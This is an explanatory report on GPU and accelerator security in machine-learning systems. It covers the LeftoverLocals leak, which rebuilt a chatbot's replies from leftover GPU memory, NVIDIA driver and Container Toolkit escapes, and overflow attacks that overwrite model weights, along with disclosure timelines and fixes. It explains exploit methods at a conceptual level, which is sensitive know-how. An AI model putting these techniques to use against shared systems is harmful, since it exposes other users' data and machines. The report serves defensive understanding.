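These results have limits. An attacker who can load kernel code already controls the machine, so the main gain was stealth. The cards came from NVIDIA's Fermi and Kepler generations, which were no longer new in 2017. The full firmware attack worked only with nouveau, an open-source driver that outsiders developed. On NVIDIA's own firmware, the researchers confirmed only that they could insert simple code. NVIDIA had also begun to require signed firmware with the Maxwell generation, and the researchers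 expected this to complicate or prevent the attack.

In 2017, Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPUs were unsuitable as secure coprocessors and could not belong to a system's trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NVIDIA's later confidential computing design adds hardware and firmware so that the GPU can be part of that base. The 2017 conclusion doesn't automatically apply to this design, but their objection that GPU behaviour is undocumented and changes still applies.

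Follow-up was slow. Zhu and colleagues left the Pascal generation, which was already on sale, to future work. A year later, Mittal and colleagues repeated the point about the shifting boundary between hardware and software. Researchers kept publishing individual attacks, but the 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* still described GPU security as "just starting to be explored".

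### Open code and reviewed code

For years NVIDIA refused to open its graphics drivers, citing trade secrets (Killian, 2022, *NVIDIA Embraces Open Source GPU Kernel Drivers, Starting In The Datacenter*). In May 2022 it published the source of its Linux kernel-mode driver for the Turing generation and later, naming outside review as one of the benefits. In 2024 NVIDIA made the open version the default, and its Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms require it. Older generations, including Pascal and Volta, still need the closed driver.

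The release left a large part of the stack closed, since the open driver uses the same closed firmware and user-mode software as before. NVIDIA says a new driver architecture, built around the GPU System Processor, made it possible to offer the open code for data centres. Outsiders can now read the driver's requests to this processor, but not the firmware that carries them out.

| Part of the stack | NVIDIA | AMD |
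|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Brief public tables | Published manuals |
| User-mode compute software | Mostly closed | Open (ROCm) |
| Kernel-mode driver on Linux | Open since 2022, for Turing and later | Open |
| Firmware | Closed | Partly documented; scheduler source still unreleased in May 2024 |

Opening the driver seems to have helped. Yan and colleagues describe a growing body of research since 2022, much of it about security, including work on detecting malicious GPU activity from the driver's state and on side channels between the partitions of a shared GPU. Gu and colleagues also relied on the open driver, which let them intercept its traffic with the firmware. But the AI boom raised interest in GPUs during the same years, so the release probably doesn't account for all of this research.

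AMD's experience shows that openness alone is not enough. Trail of Bits praises AMD's open compute software, ROCm, as available for independent evaluation. Yet AMD's GPUs had the 2024 memory leak, and testers did not observe it on NVIDIA devices, according to CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure. Trail of Bits suggests that NVIDIA may have been aware of such leaks because researchers had already found several on its GPUs. Earlier research fits this explanation, since nearly all the work that Mittal and colleagues surveyed in 2018 used NVIDIA hardware, and they list only three papers that tested AMD's.

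One open-source driver for AMD GPUs, part of the Mesa project, tried to clear the affected memory with a separate GPU program, but another user's program could run first. Anyone could have read that code before 2024, but someone had to look for this kind of flaw to find it.

The comparison covers only one kind of flaw, and AMD's stack was not completely open, so this one leak does not show that closed code is safer. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reports that AMD documented its scheduler firmware in May 2024, after the start-up Tiny Corp complained about problems with it, but had not yet released the source.

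Closed code is also easier to test than it may seem, because testers don't always need the source. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) describes a tool that fuzzes GPU software on real hardware and adds checks to the compiled code. The tool found 43 distinct vulnerabilities in 14 programs and libraries in under 24 hours, which suggests that nobody had tested this software in the same way before.

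### Does secrecy slow attackers?

Vendors can reply that hidden details hinder attackers too. Mittal and colleagues partly agree, noting that the obscurity of GPUs and cloud systems makes attacks harder to launch. The work of Zhu and colleagues also supports this point. Most of NVIDIA's driver was closed in 2017, but the functions that controlled memory mapping were in a small part that NVIDIA shipped as source code, which made it easier to find what to change. Their firmware attack likewise went furthest where the firmware's source was public.

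Secrecy didn't keep the researchers out for long. Volunteers had already worked out many of the GPU's undocumented controls to write their own driver, and the researchers used their published findings. The leaks that Di Pietro and colleagues found in 2013 required no secret knowledge. Secrecy also hinders a reviewer more than an attacker, because a reviewer has to understand the whole component, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

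A vendor can have its code examined without publishing it, as Google's review of Intel TDX showed. Secrecy can give a vendor time, which is useful if the vendor uses it for a review like that one.

### Expensive hardware and scarce skills

Accelerators may have been examined later than processors because data-centre GPUs are expensive and few people understand both their internals and security. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s, but they tested confidential computing on only one because it was not available across several GPUs.

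Cost is less of an obstacle to studying other parts of the stack. NVIDIA says that its desktop and laptop driver also runs advanced AI workloads in the cloud. Di Pietro and colleagues found leaks on a GT 640, a cheap consumer card, as well as on a server card, and Trail of Bits demonstrated its attack on a gaming card. Price is a good reason for a university not to study confidential computing on an H100, but a poor one for large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, which own many data-centre GPUs.

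Tyler Sorensen, who found the 2024 leak for Trail of Bits, was also an assistant professor and helped specify how memory behaves in GPU programming standards. Few security consultants have that background. But Trail of Bits considered the attack itself simple enough for amateur programmers, at least as far as obtaining the leaked data, so the scarce skill in this case was probably knowing where to look for the flaw.

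### Buyers paid for speed

Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that GPU makers were trading security for performance. Zhu and colleagues found a clear example in the IOMMU. Several major Linux distributions left Intel's version off by default, mainly because it slowed data transfers and conflicted with some devices and features. For example, it conflicted with NVIDIA's direct transfer between GPUs, which machines with several GPUs needed for high performance.

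AMD faced a similar choice after the 2024 leak. Its fix is a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. An administrator has to turn the mode on, and AMD expects it to reduce performance where several processes would otherwise run together. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* reports that the mode also clears local memory. AMD offers the same mode for a separate leak through registers, described in AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*.

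Some checks, though, add little running time. When Di Pietro and colleagues made a simple GPU program clear its local memory, it took 0.27 milliseconds longer on a server card and 1.66 milliseconds longer on the consumer card, however much memory it cleared. They considered this negligible. The delay could add up for a neural network, which launches many GPU programs in a row, but NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs now appear to clear local memory already. Clearing device memory was a bigger problem, because the added time rose in proportion to the amount of memory.

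Demand for speed also explains missing protections better than missing reviews, since examining a driver doesn't slow it down. But a vendor has less reason to pay for a review if its customers would refuse fixes that slow the hardware. Azure did insist on security assessments, but the results were private, so other buyers could not use them to compare vendors on security as they could on speed.

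## Data left behind in GPU memory

Programs running on a GPU use the same local memory one after another, and each copies in the values it uses repeatedly. If nothing erases those values when a program finishes, the next program can read them, even if it belongs to a different user. In September 2023, Trail of Bits reported this flaw in GPUs from several vendors and named it LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969). The firm used it as the main example for its broader claim about unreviewed parts of the machine learning stack.

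### A writer, a listener and a marker

Page tables do not prevent this leak because they control access to device memory and main memory but not local memory. Any program running on a compute unit can use that unit's local memory. Isolation therefore depends on whether the previous program's data is still there when the next program starts.

In GPU programming languages, reading local memory before writing to it is "undefined behaviour", which means the language doesn't specify the result. On the affected GPUs, the result could be the previous program's data. The GPU doesn't check for or log such reads, so a victim has almost no way of noticing. Programmers expect much stricter isolation on a CPU. "In the CPU world, even a bit is too much to reveal," Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits told WIRED, according to TechRadar.

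To test a GPU, the researchers used two programs that could run as different users or in different containers. One program, the writer, filled local memory with a known marker value. The other, the listener, copied whatever it found in local memory, without writing there first, into device memory, where an ordinary process could examine it. The researchers ran both programs repeatedly and concluded that the GPU leaked data if the listener reliably found the marker.

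Without the marker, the researchers could easily have mistaken harmless leftover values for a leak. On three devices with Arm GPUs, the listener found nonzero values but never the marker. Arm told CERT/CC that its GPU had reused memory within a single process and that no data had passed between processes.

The listener needs no special privileges beyond the ability to run GPU programs, and its GPU code can be shorter than ten lines. Trail of Bits also used the leak as a covert channel, a hidden way for two programs to communicate.

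The amount of data a listener can collect depends on the size of the GPU. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a gaming card, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes (65,536 bytes) of local memory each, so a listener can collect about 5.5 megabytes after each GPU program. The demonstration used a language model with seven billion parameters and about 33 layers. Multiplying 5.5 megabytes by the number of layers gives about 181 megabytes, the figure Trail of Bits reports for each query.

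This is an upper limit for a single pass through the model. It assumes that every layer fills the local memory and that the listener runs after each one. But a reply takes many passes, one for each token (a word or part of a word), so the listener gets a new chance each time.

### Rebuilding a reply from its last step

In the main demonstration, the victim chats with an open model, WizardLM, through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attacker, another process on the same GPU, has to work out the model's reply from the numbers left in local memory, without reading the victim's screen or files.

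Even 181 megabytes is far too little to recover the whole calculation, because many single layers have weights and inputs of hundreds of megabytes. When a GPU multiplies two large matrices, it keeps a tile of each in local memory, so roughly half of what the listener collects is weights and half is input. The listener therefore gets about 2.5 megabytes of weights per layer, or about 80 megabytes over 33 layers.

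If the weights are public, the attacker only has to identify the victim's model from the 80 megabytes and can then download a complete copy. Trail of Bits assumed that identifying the model would be straightforward.

The listener can then recover the reply from the input to the last layer. This input is about 4 kilobytes and fits easily into local memory, while the layer's weight matrix is far too big to steal. The GPU uses the input repeatedly as it works through the matrix, so a well-optimised program keeps all of it in local memory, where the listener can copy it whole.

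The earlier layers have already done nearly all the computation, and those 4 kilobytes hold the result. The attacker multiplies the stolen input by the public weight matrix, just as the victim's GPU did, and obtains the next token of the reply. Repeating this for each token reproduces the model's side of the conversation. The method doesn't recover the user's prompts directly, although a reply often makes the question obvious.

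The attacker's copy of the reply repeated a token if the attacker's program ran twice before the model produced another, and missed a token if the program ran too late. Sometimes the attacker mistook data from another layer for the last layer's input and got a junk token. A partly corrupted input could also produce a token close in meaning to the right one. In one example, the copy wrongly included "Facebook" in a text that mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. Trail of Bits considered the copy more than good enough to reveal the reply, but gave an example rather than a measured error rate.

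The researchers also changed the victim's software, llama.cpp. Its own routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector kept partial results in local memory, not the whole input. For the demonstration, they replaced it with a routine that follows the usual advice for fast GPU code. They believed a more complicated calculation could achieve the same result against the original routine, but they did not carry it out. The demonstration therefore shows that a common way of writing this routine exposes replies, but not that the version of llama.cpp in use at the time exposed them. The underlying leak did not depend on the change, since the researchers had already shown it with the writer and listener.

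Secret weights would also have stopped this attack, because a listener could still collect the last layer's input but would lack the matrix that turns it into a token. Trail of Bits therefore considered open models particularly susceptible. Anyone can inspect an open model, which people often argue makes it safer, but inspection doesn't reveal whether the GPU running the model leaks data.

### Devices, vendors and 125 days

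Trail of Bits says it tested 11 devices from seven vendors, although its tables list 14 devices. It saw the marker on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google later found the leak on some GPUs from a fourth vendor, Imagination.

| GPU vendor | Devices tested | What the listener found | Response by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (third generation), MacBook Air M2 | The marker | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips |
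| AMD | Two gaming cards, one processor with built-in graphics | The marker | Confirmed the leak and planned a new operating mode |
| Qualcomm | Two phones | The marker | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | One Motorola phone | Only zeros, but Google found the leak on other devices | A driver fix for its customers in December 2023 |
| Arm | Two Pixel phones, one Samsung tablet | Other values, but not the marker | No data crossed between processes |
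| NVIDIA | One gaming card | Only zeros | Investigated and found its products unaffected |
| Intel | One small desktop computer | Only zeros | No reply to Trail of Bits |

The tests that found no leftover data covered very few devices. The only NVIDIA GPU the researchers tested was a GeForce RTX 4070. They did not test the server GPUs that run most large models, so the assurance about those comes from NVIDIA's own statement.

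Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later, CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set 11 December as a provisional publication date. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report within a week of its submission, and NVIDIA replied on 29 September that its products did not have the flaw. The Khronos Group, the industry body responsible for Vulkan and OpenCL, also received the report that month and put the researchers in touch with several vendors.

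In November, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024 because vendors had asked for more time. Trail of Bits says vendors had 125 days in total, though 130 days passed between its first report and publication. Apple did not respond until 13 January, despite several attempts to reach it through CERT/CC. Google's news about Imagination arrived on 14 January, two days before publication.

Microsoft, which makes Windows but not the affected GPUs, told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case. Microsoft didn't say in the published statement whose design it meant. It may have considered the problem one for GPU vendors to solve, but the leak occurred on Windows, where the researchers tested one of the AMD cards.

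### Why a separate clearing step failed

One fix is to overwrite local memory with zeros after each GPU program. Mesa's open-source driver for AMD GPUs already did this, but it launched the clearing step as a separate GPU program. Trail of Bits identified this separate launch as a fundamental flaw. Trail of Bits also saw the marker on two AMD devices running Mesa's driver.

Suppose Alice's program has just finished, and both Bob's program and the program that clears her data are waiting in the queue. The GPU generally runs one program to completion before starting another, but nothing forces it to run the clearing program before Bob's. If Bob's runs first, it can copy everything Alice left behind before the clearing program erases it. An attacker who keeps launching new programs has a good chance of eventually getting one to run before the clearing program. A faster clearing program would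 not prevent this, because the problem is the order in which the programs run.

After Alice's program uses a piece of local memory, that memory must therefore be fully cleared before any other user's program starts using it.

Alice's program could clear local memory itself as its last action. GPUs usually switch users only between programs, so Bob's program could not run until the memory had been zeroed. Trail of Bits suggested this to users who had no patch from their vendor, but warned that many would find it difficult. These users would have to change every GPU program that uses local memory, including those deep inside optimised mathematics libraries. A compiler may also delete the clearing instructions because nothing in the program reads the zeros, and few tools exist for checking the compiled code. A program that crashes would presumably never reach those instructions, which is another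 reason to have the driver or the hardware clear the memory.

A system can also clear the memory just before the next program reads it, provided that the program cannot skip this step. WebGPU, an interface that lets web pages run programs on the GPU, initialises local memory and adds checks to each program. The researchers' WebGPU listener found only zeros, even on GPUs that leaked through other interfaces. But these protections apply only to programs that use WebGPU, so an ordinary application on the same machine can use OpenCL or Vulkan to read what a web page left behind, unless something else has cleared the memory. The checks also slow programs down, and a compiler bug might let an attacker get around them. For these reasons, Trail of Bits wanted the fix at a lower level, such as the driver.

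### Fixes since January 2024

AMD's later fix follows the clearing rule. It added an optional mode in which users' programs take turns, so the GPU can always clear its memory between users. According to *AMDGPU Process Isolation* in the Linux kernel documentation, the driver finishes clearing local memory and registers before the GPU receives any new task. Phoronix reports that the firmware of the GPU's command processor performs this step between processes. Another user's program therefore can't run before the clearing, which was possible with Mesa's method. An administrator can also run the clearing manually, for example when someone logs out of a single-user computer.

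AMD took much longer to deliver the mode than it expected. In January 2024 it was aiming for March, according to ITPro, but it began the rollout in May. The MI300X, a server accelerator, was among the first products to get a fix. Owners of the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the demonstration, did not get the Windows driver until June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. The mode also addresses the separate leak through registers. In February 2026, AMD was still updating its bulletin on that leak with driver versions for embedded chips and processors with built-in graphics.

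Because the mode is off by default, a fully updated machine can still leak data if its administrator doesn't know about the setting or doesn't want to lose performance. Leaving it off may be sensible when one person uses the whole machine, but on a shared server it can let users read data left behind by others.

Apple confirmed only that its A17 and M3 chips contain fixes. TechRadar concluded that millions of older iPhones, iPads and MacBooks probably remained vulnerable. But when the researchers tested again on 10 January 2024, the older iPad Air no longer leaked, while the MacBook Air with an M2 chip still did. Apple had evidently changed something on at least one older device, but it did not tell the researchers which devices had received patches. It is unclear whether Apple later fixed the M2.

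Qualcomm's firmware patch covered some of its devices, and Trail of Bits warned that others might still leak data. Qualcomm told users to install updates as their device makers released them, so the patch reaches a phone only if its manufacturer distributes it. It is unclear how many phones received it. Google included protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in the ChromeOS versions it planned to release on the day of the disclosure.

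Keshri (2023), in *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, recorded the AMD leak in the bug tracker of Red Hat, which distributes Linux. The entry still had the status "NEW" when it was last modified in September 2025. The status may just be out of date, so customers can't tell from it whether Red Hat has dealt with the leak.

### Leaks in registers and device memory

Researchers had found leaks like this on NVIDIA GPUs by 2013, when Di Pietro and colleagues published theirs. Trail of Bits credits earlier academic work with showing that NVIDIA's GPUs leaked through several kinds of memory, including local memory, and also in virtualised environments. Other researchers had recovered parts of the images that another process was drawing. The earlier studies of leaks between processes covered only NVIDIA's GPUs and did not consider machine learning. LeftoverLocals showed that other vendors' GPUs leaked too, and that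 the leaked data could include a chatbot's replies.

These findings may be why NVIDIA's GPU did not leak, as Trail of Bits suggests, but NVIDIA has not confirmed this. In its statement to CERT/CC, NVIDIA did not say when or why its GPUs began to clear local memory. Intel's GPU also returned only zeros, even though nearly all the earlier research concerned NVIDIA, so a vendor can evidently prevent this leak without being prompted by published attacks.

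Three AMD bulletins describe similar flaws in different kinds of GPU memory. The first, in January 2024, concerned local memory. The second, that August, concerned registers, after Pustelnik, Saß and Seifert of the Technical University of Berlin described how a program might read pixel data that another had left there. The third, *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, published in February 2025, concerned device memory, which AMD's Linux drivers had not cleared sufficiently before another process could read it. AMD fixed this in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD doesn't believe that products using its ROCm compute software had the third flaw, so the data-centre chips that run large models with ROCm were probably safe from it.

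Tyler Sorensen, who had found LeftoverLocals, was among those who reported the device memory leak. AMD also thanks Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss for reporting it separately. In just over 13 months, AMD had acknowledged leftover data in its GPUs' registers, local memory and device memory. A review that listed every storage area passed from one user to another, and tested each with a marker, would have had a good chance of finding all three leaks.

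### Who could listen

To exploit LeftoverLocals, an attacker must run a program, called a listener, on the victim's GPU while the victim is using it. Trail of Bits saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, on Windows and Mac desktops, and between Docker containers. If a company or university let its staff share one AMD card, any of them could have read data the others left in its memory. The listener can run continuously with almost no visible loss of speed.

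As far as Trail of Bits could tell, large cloud providers rarely share a GPU this loosely and usually give a customer either the whole device or a virtual GPU. The firm believed that NVIDIA's and AMD's virtual GPUs divide the chip physically, which would prevent the leak by keeping users out of each other's local memory.

Later evidence casts some doubt on this reasoning for AMD. For the MI210 and MI300X, AMD lists one fix for leaks between virtual machines and another for leaks within a single machine. The first fix would probably have been unnecessary if virtualisation had already kept the data apart. One possible explanation is that virtual GPUs can take turns on the same compute units and leave the same kind of data behind after each turn. This does not show that any cloud provider exposed its customers, since a provider may not offer shared GPUs.

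Attackers had fewer opportunities on phones. The researchers could not get a background app to use the GPU while another app was in the foreground. The leak worked when both apps were side by side on the screen, or when the user switched quickly from the victim's app to the attacker's. Neither Apple's nor Android's documentation made these limits clear, so the researchers would not say for certain how exposed phones were.

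The leak would be even harder to exploit over the internet. WebGL, the older browser interface for graphics, does not give web pages the access to local memory that a listener needs, and WebGPU clears that memory before a page can read it. An attacker would have to get a program onto the victim's machine another way. Someone who only sends prompts to a hosted language model cannot run their own GPU programs, so they could not use this leak to read other customers' conversations.

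## Flaws in drivers and container software

The memory leak that Trail of Bits disclosed let one program read data that another had left on the GPU. A flaw in the kernel-mode driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine, because the driver runs with full privileges. The attacker can then read every user's files and the weights of every model loaded on the computer. The attacker needs only permission to run an ordinary program, not an administrator's password or physical access to the hardware.

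On Linux, programs send these requests through device files, which they open much like any other file. Quarkslab, a security firm, notes that users without special privileges can make most of the requests that NVIDIA's driver supports. NVIDIA meant these requests for its own closed libraries, but a program can bypass the libraries and call the driver directly. The driver therefore has to handle requests that a properly written library would never send.

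### How a request goes wrong

Suppose a program asks the driver to copy a list of commands into a buffer. The list sits in memory that the program and the driver share, and it begins with the number of commands. The driver should check that the list fits before copying it.

If the driver omits the check, a long list causes an out-of-bounds write, running past the end of the buffer and overwriting the kernel memory next to it.

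A driver that checks the list's length can still fail if it reads the length from shared memory again after the check. The program can change the length between the two reads, so the driver copies a longer list than the one it approved. This kind of error is called "time of check to time of use".

The program can also ask the driver to free the buffer during the copying. If the driver doesn't prevent this, it keeps writing to memory that the kernel may have given to something else, such as the record of a user's privileges. This flaw is called a use after free. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23281* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one in NVIDIA's Windows driver that an ordinary local user could trigger by winning this kind of race.

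Such errors often cause only a crash in an ordinary program, but in a driver they can corrupt the data that the kernel uses to check permissions.

### Two bugs in NVIDIA's open driver

In 2025, Quarkslab manually examined how NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver allocates and manages memory. It found two bugs that were much more dangerous when combined.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-23300, is a missing check. A program can request a type of memory that belongs to no particular GPU and then ask the driver to map it. The driver looked up the memory's GPU without checking that it had one. The resulting error caused the kernel to kill the thread handling the request.

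The second, CVE-2025-23280, turns that crash into a use after free. While the driver handles a request, it keeps a record of it on the thread's stack, the scratch memory that the kernel gives each thread. A structure shared by all requests points to that record. The driver normally removes the pointer when it finishes, but if the thread is killed first, the kernel frees the stack and the pointer remains. Quarkslab filled the freed memory with its own data, which the driver treated as a genuine record. This let the researchers read and write kernel memory and give their own process full administrative rights.

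Quarkslab demonstrated the attack on a laptop running the server version of the driver. The attack depends on precise timing, and Quarkslab expects it to fail in most cases on a machine under constant heavy load, as many servers that run models are. It also used memory from the laptop's webcam driver, so an attacker on a server without a camera would have to find a substitute. The crash leaves most of NVIDIA's driver unusable, which an administrator would probably notice.

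Quarkslab reported both bugs on 18 June 2025. In July, NVIDIA said it could not reproduce them, and Quarkslab sent a smaller demonstration. In August, NVIDIA planned to release fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to delay publication until then. Quarkslab refused because researchers normally allow 90 days, but offered 30 more days. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, 113 days after the report, so the deadline probably led it to release them about three months earlier than planned.

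INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) gives the use after free a score of 7.0, or "high", on CVSS, a common scale of severity that runs to 10. A federation of research computing sites took a stricter view. EGI's *CRITICAL risk NVIDIA use-after-free vulnerabilities* (2025) pointed to a public exploit and required sites to patch, apply a mitigation or remove the software by 24 October. Sites that failed to act risked suspension. Research computers often have many users who can run their own programs, which may explain the higher rating. (EGI pairs the use after free with CVE-2025-23330, a different number from the one Quarkslab gives for the crash.)

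NVIDIA's patch may not fix the whole problem. The company added the missing check and wrote a safer way to store the records, but Quarkslab found the safer version in only one function. Other functions still keep their records on the stack, so another bug that kills a thread at the wrong moment might make the same attack possible again, though Quarkslab had not tested this. A review of the whole driver would look for every use of the unsafe pattern, while a bug report tends to lead to a fix only for the reported code.

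Open source helped Quarkslab, which built its requests with definitions that NVIDIA publishes alongside the driver. Outside reviewers can also now tell more easily which kernel modules to examine. According to a recent edition of NVIDIA's *CUDA Features Archive*, the R615 driver packages released separately from CUDA 13.4 no longer include the closed modules, and supported Linux systems use the open ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that GPUBreach, an attack that starts by corrupting GPU memory, must also exploit memory-safety flaws in NVIDIA's driver to reach the rest of the computer.

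### Phone drivers

Phones isolate apps from one another and make them ask permission to use the camera or read contacts, but apps need no permission to use the GPU. The Black Hat conference presentation *The Way to Android Root* (2024) gives this as one reason to attack Android through its GPU driver, along with the driver's powerful functions and complexity. A malicious app that exploits the driver can escape Android's restrictions on apps.

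The presenters chose Qualcomm's Adreno GPU because most of Qualcomm's phone chips include it and its design had recently changed. They found and exploited CVE-2024-23380 in its kernel-mode driver. This driver manages memory that the app, the CPU and the GPU share, so a mistake about which of them owns a page can expose memory far beyond what the GPU is working on.

Arm's Mali driver has similar problems. In May 2024, STAR Labs' *GPUAF* showed how to adapt a general technique for exploiting GPU drivers to Google's Pixel 8 phone. A general technique is more worrying than a single bug because attackers can reuse it after a vendor fixes the original flaw. The joint review by Google and Arm found more memory flaws in the Pixel's version of the driver.

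Attackers have exploited flaws in phone GPU drivers in real attacks. These drivers have had more public scrutiny than the drivers for server accelerators, probably because test phones are cheap and a successful attack gives access to someone's messages and photos.

### Escaping from a GPU container

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, noticed that AI service providers often ran different customers' models in containers that shared one GPU. They wondered whether one customer could reach another's models, prompts or data through the GPU. They first studied NVIDIA's kernel modules and programming tools, but set the GPU research aside when they found so many possible ways to attack the NVIDIA Container Toolkit.

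The toolkit connects containers to the GPU. A container normally can't see the host's devices or files, so the toolkit runs on the host and places the required device files and libraries inside the container. It does this while the container is starting, before all the usual restrictions apply. At that point the toolkit has high privileges, but it works with files that came from whoever built the container's image.

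Wiz found a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, CVE-2024-0132, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. To support different versions of CUDA, the toolkit looked for certain libraries in the image and made them available elsewhere in the container. It checked where the libraries' paths led before using them, but an attacker could prepare an image in which the toolkit's own actions changed a path's destination after the check. The toolkit would then mount the host's entire file system inside the container.

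At first, the attacker could only read the host's files. But those files included a control channel for the host's container software, and the channel still accepted commands. The attacker could take over the machine by using it to start a new container with full privileges.

The flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, Wiz could have compromised an entire cluster of machines shared by several customers. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes Wiz's work with Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problems in their services. The flaw exposed the host's files even under gVisor, Google's stronger form of container isolation, although the last step of the takeover needed changes on some versions of Linux.

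Wiz says that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments, though strangers could not necessarily attack all of them. The attacker has to get a malicious image onto the machine, which is easy where a service accepts customers' images and much harder where a company runs only its own. Wiz sells products that find vulnerable machines, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how many there are.

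### A fix that did not work

NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September 2024, only 25 days after Wiz's report. By 2 October, AWS had updated the affected images for its Kubernetes service, according to Wiz (2024). Customers who installed the patch had reason to think they were safe.

They were still exposed because the patch did not fully solve the problem, as NVIDIA's own security team found. Wiz withheld the technical details while NVIDIA worked on another patch. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* describes the same weakness, which its researchers found when they reviewed the patch. A Huawei researcher also found a way around the patch, described in *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025). Since several groups found this gap, a thorough retest before release would probably have found it too.

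NVIDIA gave the bypass its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in version 1.17.4. The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) reported the advisory in February 2025, more than four months after the first patch. Trend Micro adds that version 1.17.4 is still vulnerable if an administrator turns on the option to use CUDA compatibility libraries from the container. NVIDIA had therefore protected most customers by turning that option off by default.

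### The contest entry of 2025

Wiz demonstrated its next escape at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest with an AI category, and reported it to NVIDIA there on 17 May 2025. *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* (Brownie2019), a news item reposted on a security forum, gives the prize as $30,000.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how CVE-2025-23266 let an attacker run code from a container image on the host as an administrator. When a container starts, NVIDIA's container toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full privileges. The helper took some of its settings from the container's image, including one that tells Linux to load extra code into a program. An attacker could use that setting to make the helper load code from the image. The attack needed no memory corruption or precise timing, and the image's build file was three lines long.

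NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the report. Three days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

| Flaw | Component | CVSS score | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Container Toolkit | 9.0 | 1 September 2024 | 26 September 2024, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Container Toolkit | 8.3 | After the first patch | By February 2025 |
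| CVE-2025-23266 | Container Toolkit | 9.0 | 17 May 2025 | 15 July 2025 |
| CVE-2025-23280 | Linux kernel-mode driver | 7.0 | 18 June 2025 | 9 October 2025 |

All three toolkit flaws arose in code that handles CUDA compatibility libraries. The first report had shown that this code took input from an untrusted image and acted on it with high privileges. A review of everything else the feature took from the image might have found the third flaw before contestants did.

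Customers who had avoided the first flaw could still be exposed to the second. CVE-2024-0132 did not affect containers that used the Container Device Interface, a newer method of giving them access to devices. In versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only containers that used that method.

Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. The toolkit's record supports this advice. An attacker who escapes from a container inside a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach other customers.

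### Protections that GPU programs lacked

The flaws above are in software that runs on the CPU. GPU programs can also have memory errors, but for years researchers thought attackers could do little with them. Earlier studies of NVIDIA's chips had concluded that an attacker could not make the GPU run data as code, or redirect a program by changing a return address, which is where the program continues after a function ends.

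Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found both conclusions wrong for newer GPUs. They tested five models from the Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, including the V100 and A100 server cards, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024. On all five models, an overflow in a GPU program could let an attacker redirect the program or insert new code.

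These attacks are old, and CPUs have had standard defences against them for many years:

- CPU systems generally don't let a program both write to a page of memory and run code from it. NVIDIA's page tables had no setting to stop the GPU from running data as code. They did have one to make code read-only, and it worked when the researchers switched it on, but the driver left it off.
- Compilers for CPUs can put a secret value, called a stack canary, next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address changes the canary first, and the program stops. NVIDIA's GPU programs had no canaries.
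- Operating systems load code at random addresses so that an attacker can't easily find it. NVIDIA's driver did this for most GPU code, but it always loaded one library at the same address, and that library contained code useful to an attacker. In virtual machines with NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, the driver randomised nothing.

The virtual GPU result complicates Wiz's advice. A virtual machine isolates each customer more strongly, but in this case the program inside it had less protection from its own users' input.

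Guo and colleagues ran image classifiers on an A100 and attacked them as an ordinary remote user who could only submit images. An oversized image caused an overflow, which inserted code that overwrote some of the model's weights. The weights stay in GPU memory between requests, so everyone who used the model afterwards got worse answers.

Changing a tenth of the weights in the first layer reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small classifier, from about 87% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among its ten categories. A vision transformer, which is a larger model, fell from about 94% to 0.09%. Reusing code already on the GPU was much less effective, because the attacker could not choose the new values. Changing a tenth of ResNet-18's first layer this way had almost no effect, and changing the whole layer reduced the vision transformer's accuracy only to about 89%. The same pattern held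 for three small language models.

The researchers had to plant the overflow themselves because they had found none in the machine learning frameworks. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after an overflow in a GPU program, but not how often overflows occur. An earlier study they cite found 13 overflows in seven of 175 common GPU programs. The vulnerabilities that cuFuzz later found in GPU software make such a flaw more plausible, though an attacker would still need one that a remote user can trigger.

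The attack also stays inside one process, so it would endanger customers of the same hosted model, who share a process, but not a co-tenant with a separate process.

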